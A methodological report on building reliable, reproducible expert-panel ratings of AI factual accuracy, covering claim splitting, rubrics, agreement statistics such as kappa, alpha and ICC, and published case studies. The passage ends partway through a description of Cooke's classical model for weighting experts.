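# How to design expert-panel ratings of AI factual accuracy that are reliable and reproducible

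## What an expert panel measures and how agreement is calculated

An expert panel is a group of specialists who judge the same set of AI answers under shared instructions. Companies that build AI models use panels to learn how often a model states something false, and researchers and news organisations use them to compare models. The result is usually a single score, such as the percentage of a model's statements that are true. The score depends on the model, but also on which specialists took part, their instructions and how the organisers combined their judgements. Specialists often disagree about the same answer, so a score means little without a measure of how consistent the ratings were.

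Expert panels often rate AI answers in medicine. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, found 71 studies in which people rated the answers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Panels generally had five members or fewer and rated accuracy more often than any other quality, but the meaning of accuracy varied. It covered factual correctness in 45 studies, agreement with clinical guidelines in 12, and whether the information was up to date in only four. Five studies did not define what they rated.

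### From an answer to a score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what causes stomach ulcers. The chatbot replies that infection with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* and long-term use of ibuprofen can both cause them, and adds that Barry Marshall and Robin Warren won the 2006 Nobel Prize in medicine for their work on the bacterium.

The organisers first break this answer into claims, which are statements that a rater can check one at a time. This answer contains three claims, about the bacterium, ibuprofen and the prize. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI answers about political news, used an AI model for this step and then kept only claims that made sense alone, were specific enough to check, contained a single assertion and preserved the meaning of the original answer.

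Each rater then records a verdict on every claim without seeing anyone else's. The options come from the rubric, the written criteria and scale that all raters apply. In the NewsBench rubric, the options were true and false, and raters were to choose "false" only when evidence clearly contradicted the claim. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), the ten physicians could also abstain on answers outside their expertise. In the ulcer example, two of three raters look up the prize, find that the year was 2005 and mark the claim false. The third remembers that Marshall and Warren won it and marks the claim true.

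The next step is to combine the verdicts. Under a simple majority rule, the prize claim counts as false. Philipp and colleagues also used a majority rule, but could not collect ten verdicts on every answer. All ten physicians rated the AI answers to 200 questions. Two physicians rated the answers to each of another 3,600 questions, and a third voted where the first two had not produced a majority. The extra vote settled 2,537 of 2,770 open cases. In the end, 374 of 19,000 answers (2%) still had no majority, and the researchers left them out of the accuracy scores. Wilde and colleagues instead sent disagreements to a more senior expert. This is a form of adjudication, in which a further rater or a discussion settles a disagreement under a stated rule.

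The last step is to score the model. One of the three claims in the ulcer answer is false. Over many answers, the organisers can report the average share of claims that are false, or the share of answers that contain at least one false claim. The second figure can be much higher. If 3% of claims are false and the errors fall at random, more than a third of answers with 15 claims will contain an error.

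### When an answer key is enough

Many tests of AI models need no expert panel. A program can grade a multiple-choice exam, or an arithmetic problem with one numerical answer, by comparing the model's response with a stored key. Experts may have written the key, possibly with mistakes, but nobody has to judge each new response.

A simple answer key can fail when a correct answer can take many forms. Philipp and colleagues note that open answers to medical questions vary in wording and detail, and may mix correct and incorrect information. On 3,040 of their questions, none of the five models they tested reproduced the reference answer word for word, even though the answer was only a missing word or short term. A program looking for exact matches would have marked every response wrong, but the physicians judged 59% of the responses from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to be correct.

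Rewriting every question as multiple choice would avoid the problem, but it would test something else, because picking out a correct answer is easier than producing one. A panel is therefore worth its expense mainly for open answers, especially for claims where someone has to find and weigh evidence. The two methods also work well together, as in the German study, where the physicians had the reference answer as guidance.

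### Four properties of a set of ratings

"Reliable" has a narrower meaning in measurement than its everyday sense of "trustworthy", and it helps to separate four properties that a panel's ratings may have.

Inter-rater reliability is how closely different raters agree on the same items, allowing for chance or for differences between items. Self-consistency is how closely one rater repeats their own ratings when rating the same items again. A rater who marks every rounded figure as false may be perfectly self-consistent and still disagree with a colleague who accepts rounding. This is why *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* cautions against generalising from one rater's repeated scores to other raters.

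Reproducibility is the extent to which a new panel following the same protocol reaches the same result. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) treats agreement among the raters in one study as evidence that other raters would produce the same data. For this inference to hold, the raters must work independently, the items should be close to a random sample, and raters of the same kind must be available elsewhere. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio) warns that specialists who have worked together for a long time may agree because they know the purpose of the research, and that outsiders with only the written instructions could not repeat their results. It also rules out data from raters who consulted each other, so a panel that plans to hold discussions should store the verdicts that raters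 gave beforehand.

Validity is how far the ratings match what is true. Ratings can have the other three properties without being valid because, as Artstein and Poesio put it, two observers "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong." In the 1970s, for example, most physicians blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. If a panel of specialists in 1975 had judged the claim that a bacterial infection can cause ulcers, all of them would probably have wrongly marked it false. Each would have given the same verdict a month later, and so would a second panel.

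Current panels make smaller mistakes of this kind. When senior fact-checkers at NewsBench reviewed claims that experts had marked true and an AI grader had marked false, they found errors in some. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Agreement statistics cannot reveal such errors, because they compare verdicts only with other verdicts. But when two raters give opposite verdicts on a claim that is either true or false, one of them is wrong, so low agreement limits how valid the verdicts can be.

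### The statistics

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because some matches happen by chance. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, 95% of items belong to one category. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would match on 90.5% of items, so 90% agreement would be worse than chance.

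Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which is calculated from how often each rater uses each verdict. If one rater marks 10% of claims false and the other marks 20% false, they would agree by chance on "false" for 2% of claims and on "true" for 72%, so Pₑ is 0.74. Kappa is 1 when raters agree on every claim and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

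In the German study, pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of verdicts on average, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.612. The physicians agreed more often about the answers of a weak model, Gemma 3 4B, than about those of the larger Gemma 3 27B (89.1% against 82.9%), yet kappa was lower for the weak model (0.618 against 0.656). They had judged only 13.6% of the weak model's answers correct, so much of their agreement would be expected by chance.

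Cohen's kappa is limited to two raters and treats all disagreements as equally serious. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and can treat larger disagreements on a graded scale as more serious. In Hayes and Krippendorff's illustration, five raters used a four-step scale to judge how competitive a political challenger looked in 40 newspaper articles. Alpha was 0.76 when larger gaps between ratings counted as greater disagreement, and 0.48 when all mismatches counted equally. Researchers who report alpha should therefore say how they weighted disagreements.

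Another, less obvious difference is that kappa estimates chance agreement from each rater's own verdicts, whereas alpha pools the verdicts of all raters. Kappa therefore discounts part of the disagreement between a strict rater and a lenient one. Hayes and Krippendorff regard this as a defect. Artstein and Poesio are less critical. They argue that agreement between an optimist and a pessimist is better evidence of the truth than agreement between two like-minded people, but they too recommend alpha or a closely related measure for judging whether other raters would reproduce the data. In practice, kappa and alpha are usually close. The German physicians' alpha was 0.598.

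Researchers have not settled whether 0.6 is good enough. The ten physicians' agreement narrowly qualifies as "substantial" on a widely used scale from medical research, where that label covers values above 0.6. It is too low for content analysts, who code texts for research. They tend to want 0.8, and accept values down to 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

For numerical scores, such as accuracy from 1 to 5, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation (ICC). Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For a panel, the variance of interest comes from real differences between the answers, and the rest comes from the raters. The absolute-agreement ICC counts differences in leniency between raters as unwanted variance, while the consistency ICC ignores them. If one rater always scores a point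 below another, their consistency ICC is 1 and their absolute-agreement ICC is lower. Consistency may be enough for ranking models that the same people have rated, but a published score that others will compare with their own needs absolute agreement.

Researchers can also calculate the ICC for one rater or for the mean of a panel, and the choice can change how reliable a study's ratings appear. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, a comparison of AI answers about spinal surgery, the ICC for accuracy was 0.25 for a single rater and 0.50 for the mean of three. An ICC of 0.25 means that the variance from rater noise is three times the variance between answers. Averaging three independent raters cuts the noise variance to a third, making the two equal, which gives an ICC of 0.50. Larger panels reduce the noise further in the same way. The higher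 figure applies only to the average, so if three experts rate a trial batch and the organisers then assign one expert to each remaining answer, the relevant ICC is 0.25.

### An example with 1,000 claims

The weaknesses of these statistics matter most when errors are rare. In an invented example, an AI model produces 1,000 claims, of which 30 are false, and two raters check all of them. Each rater catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 3% of the true ones, and their mistakes are statistically independent. On average, their verdicts are as follows.

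| | Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 19 | 10 | 1 | 30 |
| True claims | 1 | 56 | 913 | 970 |
| All claims | 20 | 66 | 914 | 1,000 |

The raters agree on 934 claims, or about 93%, even though fewer than half of each rater's flags are right. Each rater flags about 53 claims, of which 24 are false and 29 are true. A rater working alone would report an error rate of 5.3% for a model whose real rate is 3%.

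Kappa gives a much less flattering picture than percent agreement. Since each rater flags 5.3% of claims, chance would produce agreement on 89.9% of them:

κ = (0.9339 − 0.8994) / (1 − 0.8994) ≈ 0.34

Artstein and Poesio explain why kappa is so low here. When one category is rare, kappa is roughly the share of one rater's rare labels that the other rater also assigns. In this example, the second rater flags 20 of the 53 claims that the first rater flags, or 38%. The 914 claims that both raters pass make up nearly all of the agreement but contribute almost nothing to kappa.

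Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call it a paradox. They asked three evaluators whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 84%, yet kappa was 0.04. They recommend Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and was 0.88 for the same ratings. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also describes AC1 as less affected by rare conditions, but notes that its values are not comparable with kappa's.

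Artstein and Poesio think the low kappa values are justified, because reliability means being able to tell the categories apart. The clinical trials somewhat support this view. One of the three evaluators put all 57 trials in the "individual" category, so the high agreement doesn't show that the group could recognise a community trial. The case for kappa is even stronger for factual accuracy, because the rare category is the one that matters. In the invented example, AC1 would be about 0.93 even though the raters' flags are wrong more often than right.

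Kappa also has a drawback, because it depends on both the raters' skill and the number of errors available to find. In the next table, the two raters' skill is unchanged and only the number of false claims differs.

| False claims per 1,000 | Claims each rater flags | Agreement | Kappa | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 184 | 89% | 0.63 | 87% |
| 100 | 107 | 92% | 0.56 | 75% |
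| 30 | 53 | 93% | 0.34 | 45% |
| 10 | 38 | 94% | 0.16 | 21% |

As the model improves, percent agreement rises slightly while kappa falls sharply. The number of true claims that raters wrongly flag as false depends on the total number of true claims, which hardly changes, so wrong flags soon outnumber real errors. A model that made no errors would still appear to have an error rate of 3%. Measured differences between good models also shrink. If one model has a true error rate of 2% and another has 1%, a single rater would report about 4.5% and 3.8%, so the second model would look only slightly better despite having half the error rate.

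Current models are already in this range, with false-claim rates in NewsBench between roughly 1% and 4%. Wilde and colleagues dealt with the shortage of errors by building a test set in which 20% of claims were unsupported. This is a sensible way to test whether raters and AI graders can recognise errors, but it also raises kappa and alpha, as the first row of the table suggests. Their experts reached an alpha of 0.39 on this set, and the same experts would probably have had a lower alpha on the usual mix of claims.

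Real raters' errors are also unlikely to be independent, because raters tend to get the same difficult claims wrong. This raises their agreement without making them more accurate. A panel's report therefore needs at least percent agreement, kappa or alpha, and the proportion of claims that raters flagged. If the organisers know whether some of the claims are true, the raters' hit rate and false-alarm rate on those claims are more informative than any of these three measures.

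The two raters split on the remaining 66 claims, about ten of which are false. Some researchers would tighten the written standard so that raters apply the same rule to every claim. Others would give more weight to experts who have proved accurate on seed questions, whose true answers the organisers know or will learn. Still others would have the raters explain their verdicts to one another and then rate again. Some would leave the remaining disagreement in place and report the contested claims alongside the score.

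## The case for a strict written standard applied claim by claim

Supporters of a strict written standard think that specialists disagree largely because nobody has told them exactly what to judge. Two physicians with the same medical knowledge may give opposite verdicts on an answer because one accepts it if a patient could safely follow it, while the other requires every detail to match current guidelines. Supporters expect most of the disagreement to disappear if the organisers define the judgement narrowly and have raters apply it to one claim at a time, leaving little to resolve through weighting or discussion.

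Leaving the threshold for a correct answer undefined can have large effects on the results. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), three reviewers judged 100 AI answers to clinical questions. Two of them marked 22 and 29 answers correct, but the third marked 65 correct because she included borderline answers. The threshold also affected the main result, a comparison of the AI's answers under two conditions. One condition led by 24 percentage points under strict scoring but by only 12 under lenient scoring, and the smaller lead was not statistically significant.

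The clearest evidence that detailed instructions help comes from outside fact-checking. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) reports an experiment in which three groups of 20 people decided whether 200 online posts were hate speech. Agreement (kappa) was 0.78 in the group with detailed guidelines and 0.15 in the group with a short definition, which was no better than the 0.20 among people who relied on their own views. Supporters can therefore argue that low agreement under a one-line definition of "accurate" is weak evidence of how a full rubric would perform. But hate speech is partly a matter of definition, so guidelines can settle cases in a way that they can't settle factual questions such as whether a drug works.

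### Splitting answers into claims

A rater who gives one verdict on a long answer has to find every error in it and decide how much each one matters. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians rated whole responses to questions about diabetes. The single-rater ICC was only 0.087 for clinical accuracy, compared with 0.324 for empathy. The ICC is also low when all the answers are about equally accurate, which may explain part of this result. Still, a single clinician's accuracy score was very weak evidence of how one response compared with another.

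Whole-answer verdicts can also hide errors. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) compared the single verdicts people had given document summaries with five AI models' judgements of each sentence. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful to its source. On two of four datasets, the human verdicts consistently tracked the average of the sentence judgements more closely than they tracked this strict rule, while results on the other two were mixed. The researchers also checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had passed, and confirmed errors in 61. People seem to pass a text when most of it is right, at least when they check it against a source document.

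An answer has no natural number of claims, so an organiser has to choose how finely to split it. The ulcer answer in the previous section contained three claims, one of them false, for an error rate of 33%. If the organiser also split the sentence about the Nobel Prize into the winners, the reason for the award and the year, the answer would contain five claims and its error rate would be 20%. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns of this effect, and also that splitting can change a claim's meaning, so that raters approve a true statement the model never made.

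Evidence on whether people split texts into claims consistently is mixed. *VISTA* (2025) reports high overlap between the claims different annotators identified in an AI assistant's replies (a mean F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match). But the annotators were editing claims a program had already generated, which probably made their lists more similar. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), a study of German administrative documents, agreement still varied widely after several rounds of detailed guidelines. The annotators differed most over how finely to divide the text.

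The simplest solution is to give every rater the same list of claims and have someone check the list first. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to split medical conclusions into single facts, add missing context, and remove irrelevant or repeated facts. Two doctors then checked 469 facts from 200 sentences and found that 96% were faithful to the original and 96% could stand alone. A shared list makes the raters' verdicts comparable. But a second team that splits the same answers differently may still report a different error rate, so the published protocol should include the splitting rules.

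### Choosing the verdicts and the evidence

The next choice is how many verdicts raters can choose from. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI answers to patients' questions about pancreatic cancer, gave full credit or none for each criterion. A binary choice is quick and leaves less room for personal styles of scoring. But raters still have to put borderline cases on one side or the other, as the lenient reviewer in ClinicalBench did, so the rubric has to specify where they go.

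More rating options preserve more information, but raters may not use them consistently. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), two annotators decided whether evidence supported scientific claims. They agreed on 94% of the main labels (kappa 0.73), but when both chose "not enough information", they agreed on the exact type of gap in only 55% of cases (kappa 0.36). After the researchers merged the types into two groups, agreement rose to 93%. A panel can therefore collect detailed reasons and still base its score on a few broad verdicts.

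For factual claims, a third verdict between true and false is often useful. Jung and colleagues used "supported", "not supported" and "contradicted", which separates a claim that lacks evidence from one that conflicts with the evidence. The definition of "true" also affects the verdict. A rubric in *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) reserves "true" for claims that omit no essential context and do not mislead. A rater using that definition could refuse to mark a literally correct statistic as true if it left out a crucial comparison, while a rater whose definition covered only literal accuracy would accept it.

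Raters also need to know what counts as evidence. For each question, Jung and colleagues used a systematic review from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, as the fixed reference. This prevented disagreements caused by raters finding different web pages. Yet their two experts agreed on only 69% of verdicts about the AI's facts (kappa 0.52), so reading the same document was not enough to produce the same verdict. The method also counted true claims against the AI if the review did not mention them.

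At NewsBench, raters could search for outside sources, which suits breaking news but gives them more ways to disagree. Whether or not organisers allow such searches, they need a rule for errors in the reference. The ClinicalBench reviewer who was most lenient towards the AI was also the strictest about the reference answers, and considered only 31 of 100 fully correct. She often rejected the reference while finding the AI's answer clinically reasonable. A rubric that required raters to follow the reference would have made her agree with her colleagues more often, but she might then have repeated the reference's mistakes.

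### Setting a date and handling ambiguity

A claim can become false after an AI model writes it but before a panel checks it. Wilde and colleagues gave their raters the date of each response and had them use the information available at that time. A statement that a minister holds office would then count as true even if the minister resigned after the response was written.

This rule is fair to the model, but it can require raters to mark a false claim true. If an official casualty figure later proves to have been wrong from the start, a rater must still mark it true because the evidence supported it when the model answered. Organisers who want to know whether a claim matched reality, rather than whether the model used the available evidence well, need a different rule. In medicine, organisers can also specify which edition of a guideline applies. One PanCanBench criterion refers to version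 2.2025 of a set of American cancer guidelines.

The rubric itself may be ambiguous. An early PanCanBench criterion was the statement that high-dose vitamin C "has not been proven to improve outcomes" in any cancer. Zhao and colleagues tested their criteria by having two AI models apply them. One model gave an answer no points because it did not mention the inconclusive evidence. The other gave the same answer all ten points because it did not endorse the treatment. The revised criterion requires the answer to state explicitly that high-dose vitamin C has not been proven to work. A trial like this is an easy way to find vague wording before experts start rating.

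Rewriting the rubric does not help when the claim itself is vague or the evidence is divided. The organisers can tell raters to pass such claims, fail them, or put them in a separate category. NewsBench reserves "false" for clear contradictions, so ambiguous claims and matters of legitimate disagreement count as true. This prevents raters from marking claims false when the panel cannot prove an error, but it also rewards vague claims, because they are hard to contradict.

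### Severity and omissions

A wrong year for a Nobel Prize and a wrong dose of a drug both count as one false claim. To reflect the difference in seriousness, Zhao and colleagues gave each criterion a weight. For the question about vitamin C, an answer earned ten points for stating that the guidelines do not recommend the treatment, but only one for giving the phase of a clinical trial. An answer could lose up to ten points for misleading content.

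Experts may agree less about importance than about truth. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged individual comments from reviews of research papers. For AI-written comments, pairs of scientists agreed on correctness in 88% of cases but on significance in only 59%. If raters combine truth and severity in one score, a dispute about importance can look like a dispute about facts. It is safer to record the verdict first and rate severity separately, or to fix the weights in advance.

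Raters cannot find omissions by checking the claims in an answer, so they need a different procedure. Jung and colleagues compared the AI's facts with the Cochrane review to measure correctness, then looked for each fact from the review's conclusion in the AI's answer. The experts agreed more often on the second task (83%, kappa 0.66), probably because they only had to decide whether a known fact was present.

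*EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to 11 professional tasks, including legal summaries and clinical notes. Experts wrote or helped develop a checklist for each task, and an AI model compared each item in the answer with a reference. The checklist for legal case summaries alone took more than ten hours to create. The models tested addressed over 67% of the required items, but much of what they wrote was wrong. A checklist that only recorded whether an answer covered a topic would have given them much higher scores.

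### Rating sentences and whole answers

The most direct test of this approach for expert ratings of AI answers is CQA-Eval, by Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *LONGQAEVAL*. They collected three answers to each of 100 questions from real patients, one each from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-Instruct-405B. Six physicians rated the 300 answers, with three physicians rating each one, on correctness, relevance and whether the answer communicated risks.

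In one method, the physicians rated the answer as a whole. In the other, they saw the whole answer but rated up to six randomly chosen sentences, highlighted one at a time. Both methods had detailed written guidelines, so the experiment tested the size of the unit being rated and not the value of a rubric. A sentence can contain several claims, so it is a coarser unit than most supporters of claim-by-claim rating would choose.

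The researchers reduced the original five-point scale to three points because the finer distinctions added variation but no useful information. They also converted the sentence ratings into one binary verdict for each answer. An answer was incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, and relevant if any sentence was relevant. The table shows agreement among physicians, measured by Randolph's kappa.

| | Whole answer | Sentences, three-point scale | Sentences combined into a binary verdict |
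|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Raters agreed more on correctness when they rated individual sentences, but much less on relevance. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a rater can check a single sentence against medical knowledge, whereas its relevance depends on the sentences around it. An opening sentence about how a drug works may look irrelevant until the next sentence uses it to explain a side effect. Agreement on whether answers communicated risks was low with both methods. The researchers think this is because raters had to imagine what the answer should have included, which again suggests that a panel needs a written list to detect omissions.

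Rating individual sentences took almost twice as long as rating whole answers (460 seconds per answer compared with 239), but rating only three sentences took about as long as rating the whole answer. The three-sentence scores correlated strongly with those from six sentences (above 0.8), and their correctness ratings varied less between physicians than whole-answer ratings did.

A random sample of three sentences per answer may therefore be enough to estimate a model's average accuracy, but it is not enough to certify an individual answer. If an eight-sentence answer contains one false sentence, the sample will include it only 37.5% of the time. A panel that wants to report the share of answers with any error needs to check every sentence.

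### How the choice of kappa affects these results

Randolph's kappa ignores how often raters actually use each verdict. For a scale with *k* options, it sets chance agreement at 1/*k*:

κ = (Pₒ − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

On a three-point scale, chance agreement is always one third, so the kappas of 0.90 and 0.74 mean that the physicians agreed on about 93% of sentences and 83% of whole answers. This difference in percent agreement is real, but it does not show that the physicians were better at finding the same errors when they rated sentences.

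However, raters found very few errors when they rated individual sentences. Average correctness scores were 0.98 for GPT-4, 0.93 for Llama and 0.99 for the physicians' answers. If these scores are close to the share of "correct" verdicts, two raters who assigned verdicts at random in the same proportions would agree about 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa for the sentence ratings would then be about zero. The same rough calculation for whole answers, where the scores averaged 0.88, gives about 0.2. The advantage of sentence ratings on correctness could therefore shrink, disappear or reverse under a different statistic.

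Bologna and colleagues chose Randolph's kappa because they considered it better at capturing agreement among experts. They cite *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), which justifies the choice on the grounds that raters rarely used some of the verdicts. Like Gwet's AC1, Randolph's kappa gives raters credit for agreement that skewed verdicts would produce anyway. The effect can be large. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), agreement on the same kinds of expert ratings was generally modest by Randolph's kappa and poor by Krippendorff's alpha. The effect is smaller when verdicts are more balanced. Philipp and colleagues report a statistic that is equivalent to Randolph's kappa when there are two possible verdicts, and it averaged 0.68, compared with 0.61 for Cohen's kappa.

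The two methods also gave different results for who answered best. The physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged them whole, well below the AI models, but 0.99 when raters judged them sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters judging whole answers marked the physicians down for writing shorter ones. If so, sentence ratings are more valid as well as easier to interpret. But the researchers acknowledge that raters who look at one sentence at a time may also miss errors that arise between sentences. Without independent knowledge of which answers were correct, it is hard to tell how much each explanation contributes to the difference.

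Physicians were also no more consistent with themselves when they rated individual sentences. When they rated the same answers again at the end of the study, they repeated 97% of their whole-answer verdicts on correctness but only 86% of their sentence verdicts. Each physician re-rated only six question-answer pairs, too few to support a firm conclusion.

### What happened on the NewsBench panel

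NewsBench is a better test of how much careful guidelines can achieve, because its organisers put unusual effort into them. Senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders first described the principles they used to judge political information. Subject specialists then applied draft guidelines to examples, and the organisers revised the guidelines until agreement stopped improving. Specialists with fact-checking experience led the work on factual claims.

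The process worked well for classifying the sources that AI models cited. Raters chose among six types, including scholarly, journalistic and commercial. Alpha rose from 0.74 under the first guidelines to 0.82 under the revised ones. It was 0.83 on a new set of sources, rated by specialists who had not helped develop the guidelines. This is good evidence that people who did not write a standard can apply it consistently.

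Agreement on factual claims was much lower. Alpha was 0.47 on the claims the organisers used while developing the standard, and the 0.39 mentioned earlier came from a new set of about 300 claims. The two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. But both values are well below content analysts' minimum of 0.67.

Wilde and colleagues had asked raters to explain their verdicts, which helped them find that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard, not about the facts. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could know of the same speeches and votes but disagree about whether these amounted to "most states" or "openly say". The rule about clear contradictions should have led both to mark the claim true unless they had strong evidence against it, but they still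 had to decide what counted as strong evidence and a clear contradiction.

If most of the disagreement was about thresholds, better rules could remove it. The guidelines could define "most states" as more than half of the UN's members, and require a public statement from each state counted. In the same project, experts agreed more about whether answers were politically neutral (an alpha of 0.72 on new examples) than about whether claims were true, although neutrality sounds more subjective. For neutrality, raters followed a flowchart with named rules and concrete examples, which may have helped. Differences in the mix of verdicts may explain part of the gap, but a more detailed procedure for factual claims is worth trying.

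A strict standard for vague claims would not be easy to write. Raters will meet most types of source during training because there are only so many, but factual claims can be vague in endless ways. A definition of "most states" does not help a rater judge the next claim about what "many economists" believe.

### When agreement improves but the ratings do not

A strict rule can also raise agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. Suppose two raters are in effect guessing on 100 borderline claims, 40 of which are false. They will agree on about half. If the organisers then rule that every borderline claim counts as true, and the raters identify these claims in the same way, agreement will rise to 100%, but the panel will miss all 40 errors.

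In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers rated how much uncertainty AI models expressed. They labelled answers "hedged", "qualified" or "assertive", with "qualified" as the default for a plain statement with no sign of doubt. Their first ratings had a kappa of 0.498. After rereading the definitions and rating the answers again, they agreed on all 359 answers that both had rated, a kappa of 1.0. The default probably made agreement easier, because the raters didn't have to judge how confident a plain statement sounded. The perfect score shows that two people could apply the rule identically, but not that "qualified" is a good description of a plain statement.

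A clearer failure in the same study was that both raters marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, even though the rubric was precise and put them in a separate category for abstentions. Both raters gave this wrong label to all 19 such replies that they had both seen. Their kappa for correctness was 0.853, high by any common standard, which helped to conceal the error. After checking 468 replies, the researchers changed 247 labels.

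An answer can score well on a rubric and still contain factual errors. PanCanBench's rubrics contain 3,130 criteria for 282 questions, mostly describing what a good answer should include. OpenAI's o3 earned the highest score of 22 models, at 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than the other GPT-family models. This is possible because an answer earns points for listed content and usually loses none for a false statement that the rubric doesn't cover. For example, one model described the chemotherapy drug Abraxane as a targeted therapy. Zhao and colleagues caught such errors by splitting the answers into claims and checking each one. By that measure, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with errors in 6% of their answers.

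Even these carefully written criteria left much disagreement. Each was a complete sentence, usually with only two possible scores, and the researchers intended a premedical undergraduate to be able to apply it. Two cancer specialists in training graded answers against 424 of the criteria and reached a kappa of 0.518. This result is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the argument, that precise wording removes most disagreement.

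### The reply from supporters

Supporters can accept that some rules are arbitrary and still prefer them to unstated personal thresholds. If a panel states that borderline claims count as true, readers know what the score means, and another team can apply the same rule. The organisers can also calculate the score with borderline claims counted as true and then as false, which they cannot do if each panel member uses a private threshold. When the result changes as much as it did in ClinicalBench, readers learn that it depends on the borderline cases.

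Supporters of a strict standard can also argue that the failures above call for better procedures. Sadi and colleagues recommend comparing the labels with the rubric's categories before analysing the results, which would have exposed the missing abstentions. Raters could also record which rule they applied to each claim, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. This would show the organisers which rules cause trouble, although raters may choose a verdict first and then look for a rule to justify it. The problem in PanCanBench is even simpler to fix, by reporting coverage and factual errors as separate scores, as PanCanBench itself does.

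This reply is strong when raters disagree about conventions, such as whether to accept rounded figures or how to treat a claim that was true last month. Rules can also improve the checking. In the ulcer example, the rater who relied on memory would have found the correct year if the rubric had required a source for every date. But a rule about sources would not settle a disagreement between two specialists who have read the same trials and differ on whether a treatment works. Such cases appear to have been a minority at NewsBench but could be much more common on a panel that rates claims about new or disputed treatments.

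## The case for weighting experts by their tested accuracy

Two specialists who apply the same rule to the same evidence may still disagree because one of them has made a mistake. Supporters of performance weights want to test specialists beforehand and give more influence to the verdicts of those who make fewer mistakes. They draw mainly on the work of the mathematician Roger Cooke. Governments and companies have used his method, the classical model, to combine experts' estimates about volcanoes, ice sheets and foodborne disease.

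Cooke and his colleagues argue that credentials show what people have studied, but not how well they judge uncertain questions. Cooke therefore tests every expert on seed questions from their own field and weights them by the results. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications of this method and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, meaning that the true values were consistent with the uncertainty the experts had stated. Reputation does not seem to be a better guide than credentials. In the few studies that asked experts to rate one another, the highly rated experts tended to perform worse.

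### How the classical model works

The classical model is designed for numerical estimates. Suppose a seed question asks how many measles cases a country will report this year. Each expert gives three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An expert who answers 300, 500 and 900 thinks there is a 5% chance that the true number is below 300, an even chance that it is below 500, and a 95% chance that it is below 900. These answers divide the possible values into four intervals, to which the expert has assigned probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

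Once the true values are available, the organisers count how many fall into each interval. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, measures the mismatch as follows:

r = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

N is the number of seed questions, and the sum runs over the four intervals. The expert gave interval *i* a probability of pᵢ, and sᵢ is the share of true values that fell into it. If the shares match the probabilities exactly, r is 0. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, r approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which shows how large a mismatch chance alone would produce. The statistical accuracy score, C, is the probability of a mismatch at least this large:

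C = P(χ²₃ ≥ r)

For example, suppose that 0, 5, 4 and 1 of ten true values fall into an expert's four intervals. This is close to what the expert predicted, so C is 0.68. An overconfident expert with counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2 would score 0.10, and one with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 would score only 0.002. Because the score falls so steeply, it can vary widely between experts. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that the best expert's score in the 33 studies was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

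An expert could also score well by giving uselessly wide ranges. If all ten true values fell between the 5% and 95% quantiles, five on each side of the median, C would still be 0.55. The classical model therefore includes an information score, I, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the organisers choose a range that covers every expert's answers plus a margin. If they treat all values in that range as equally likely beforehand, the score for one question is:

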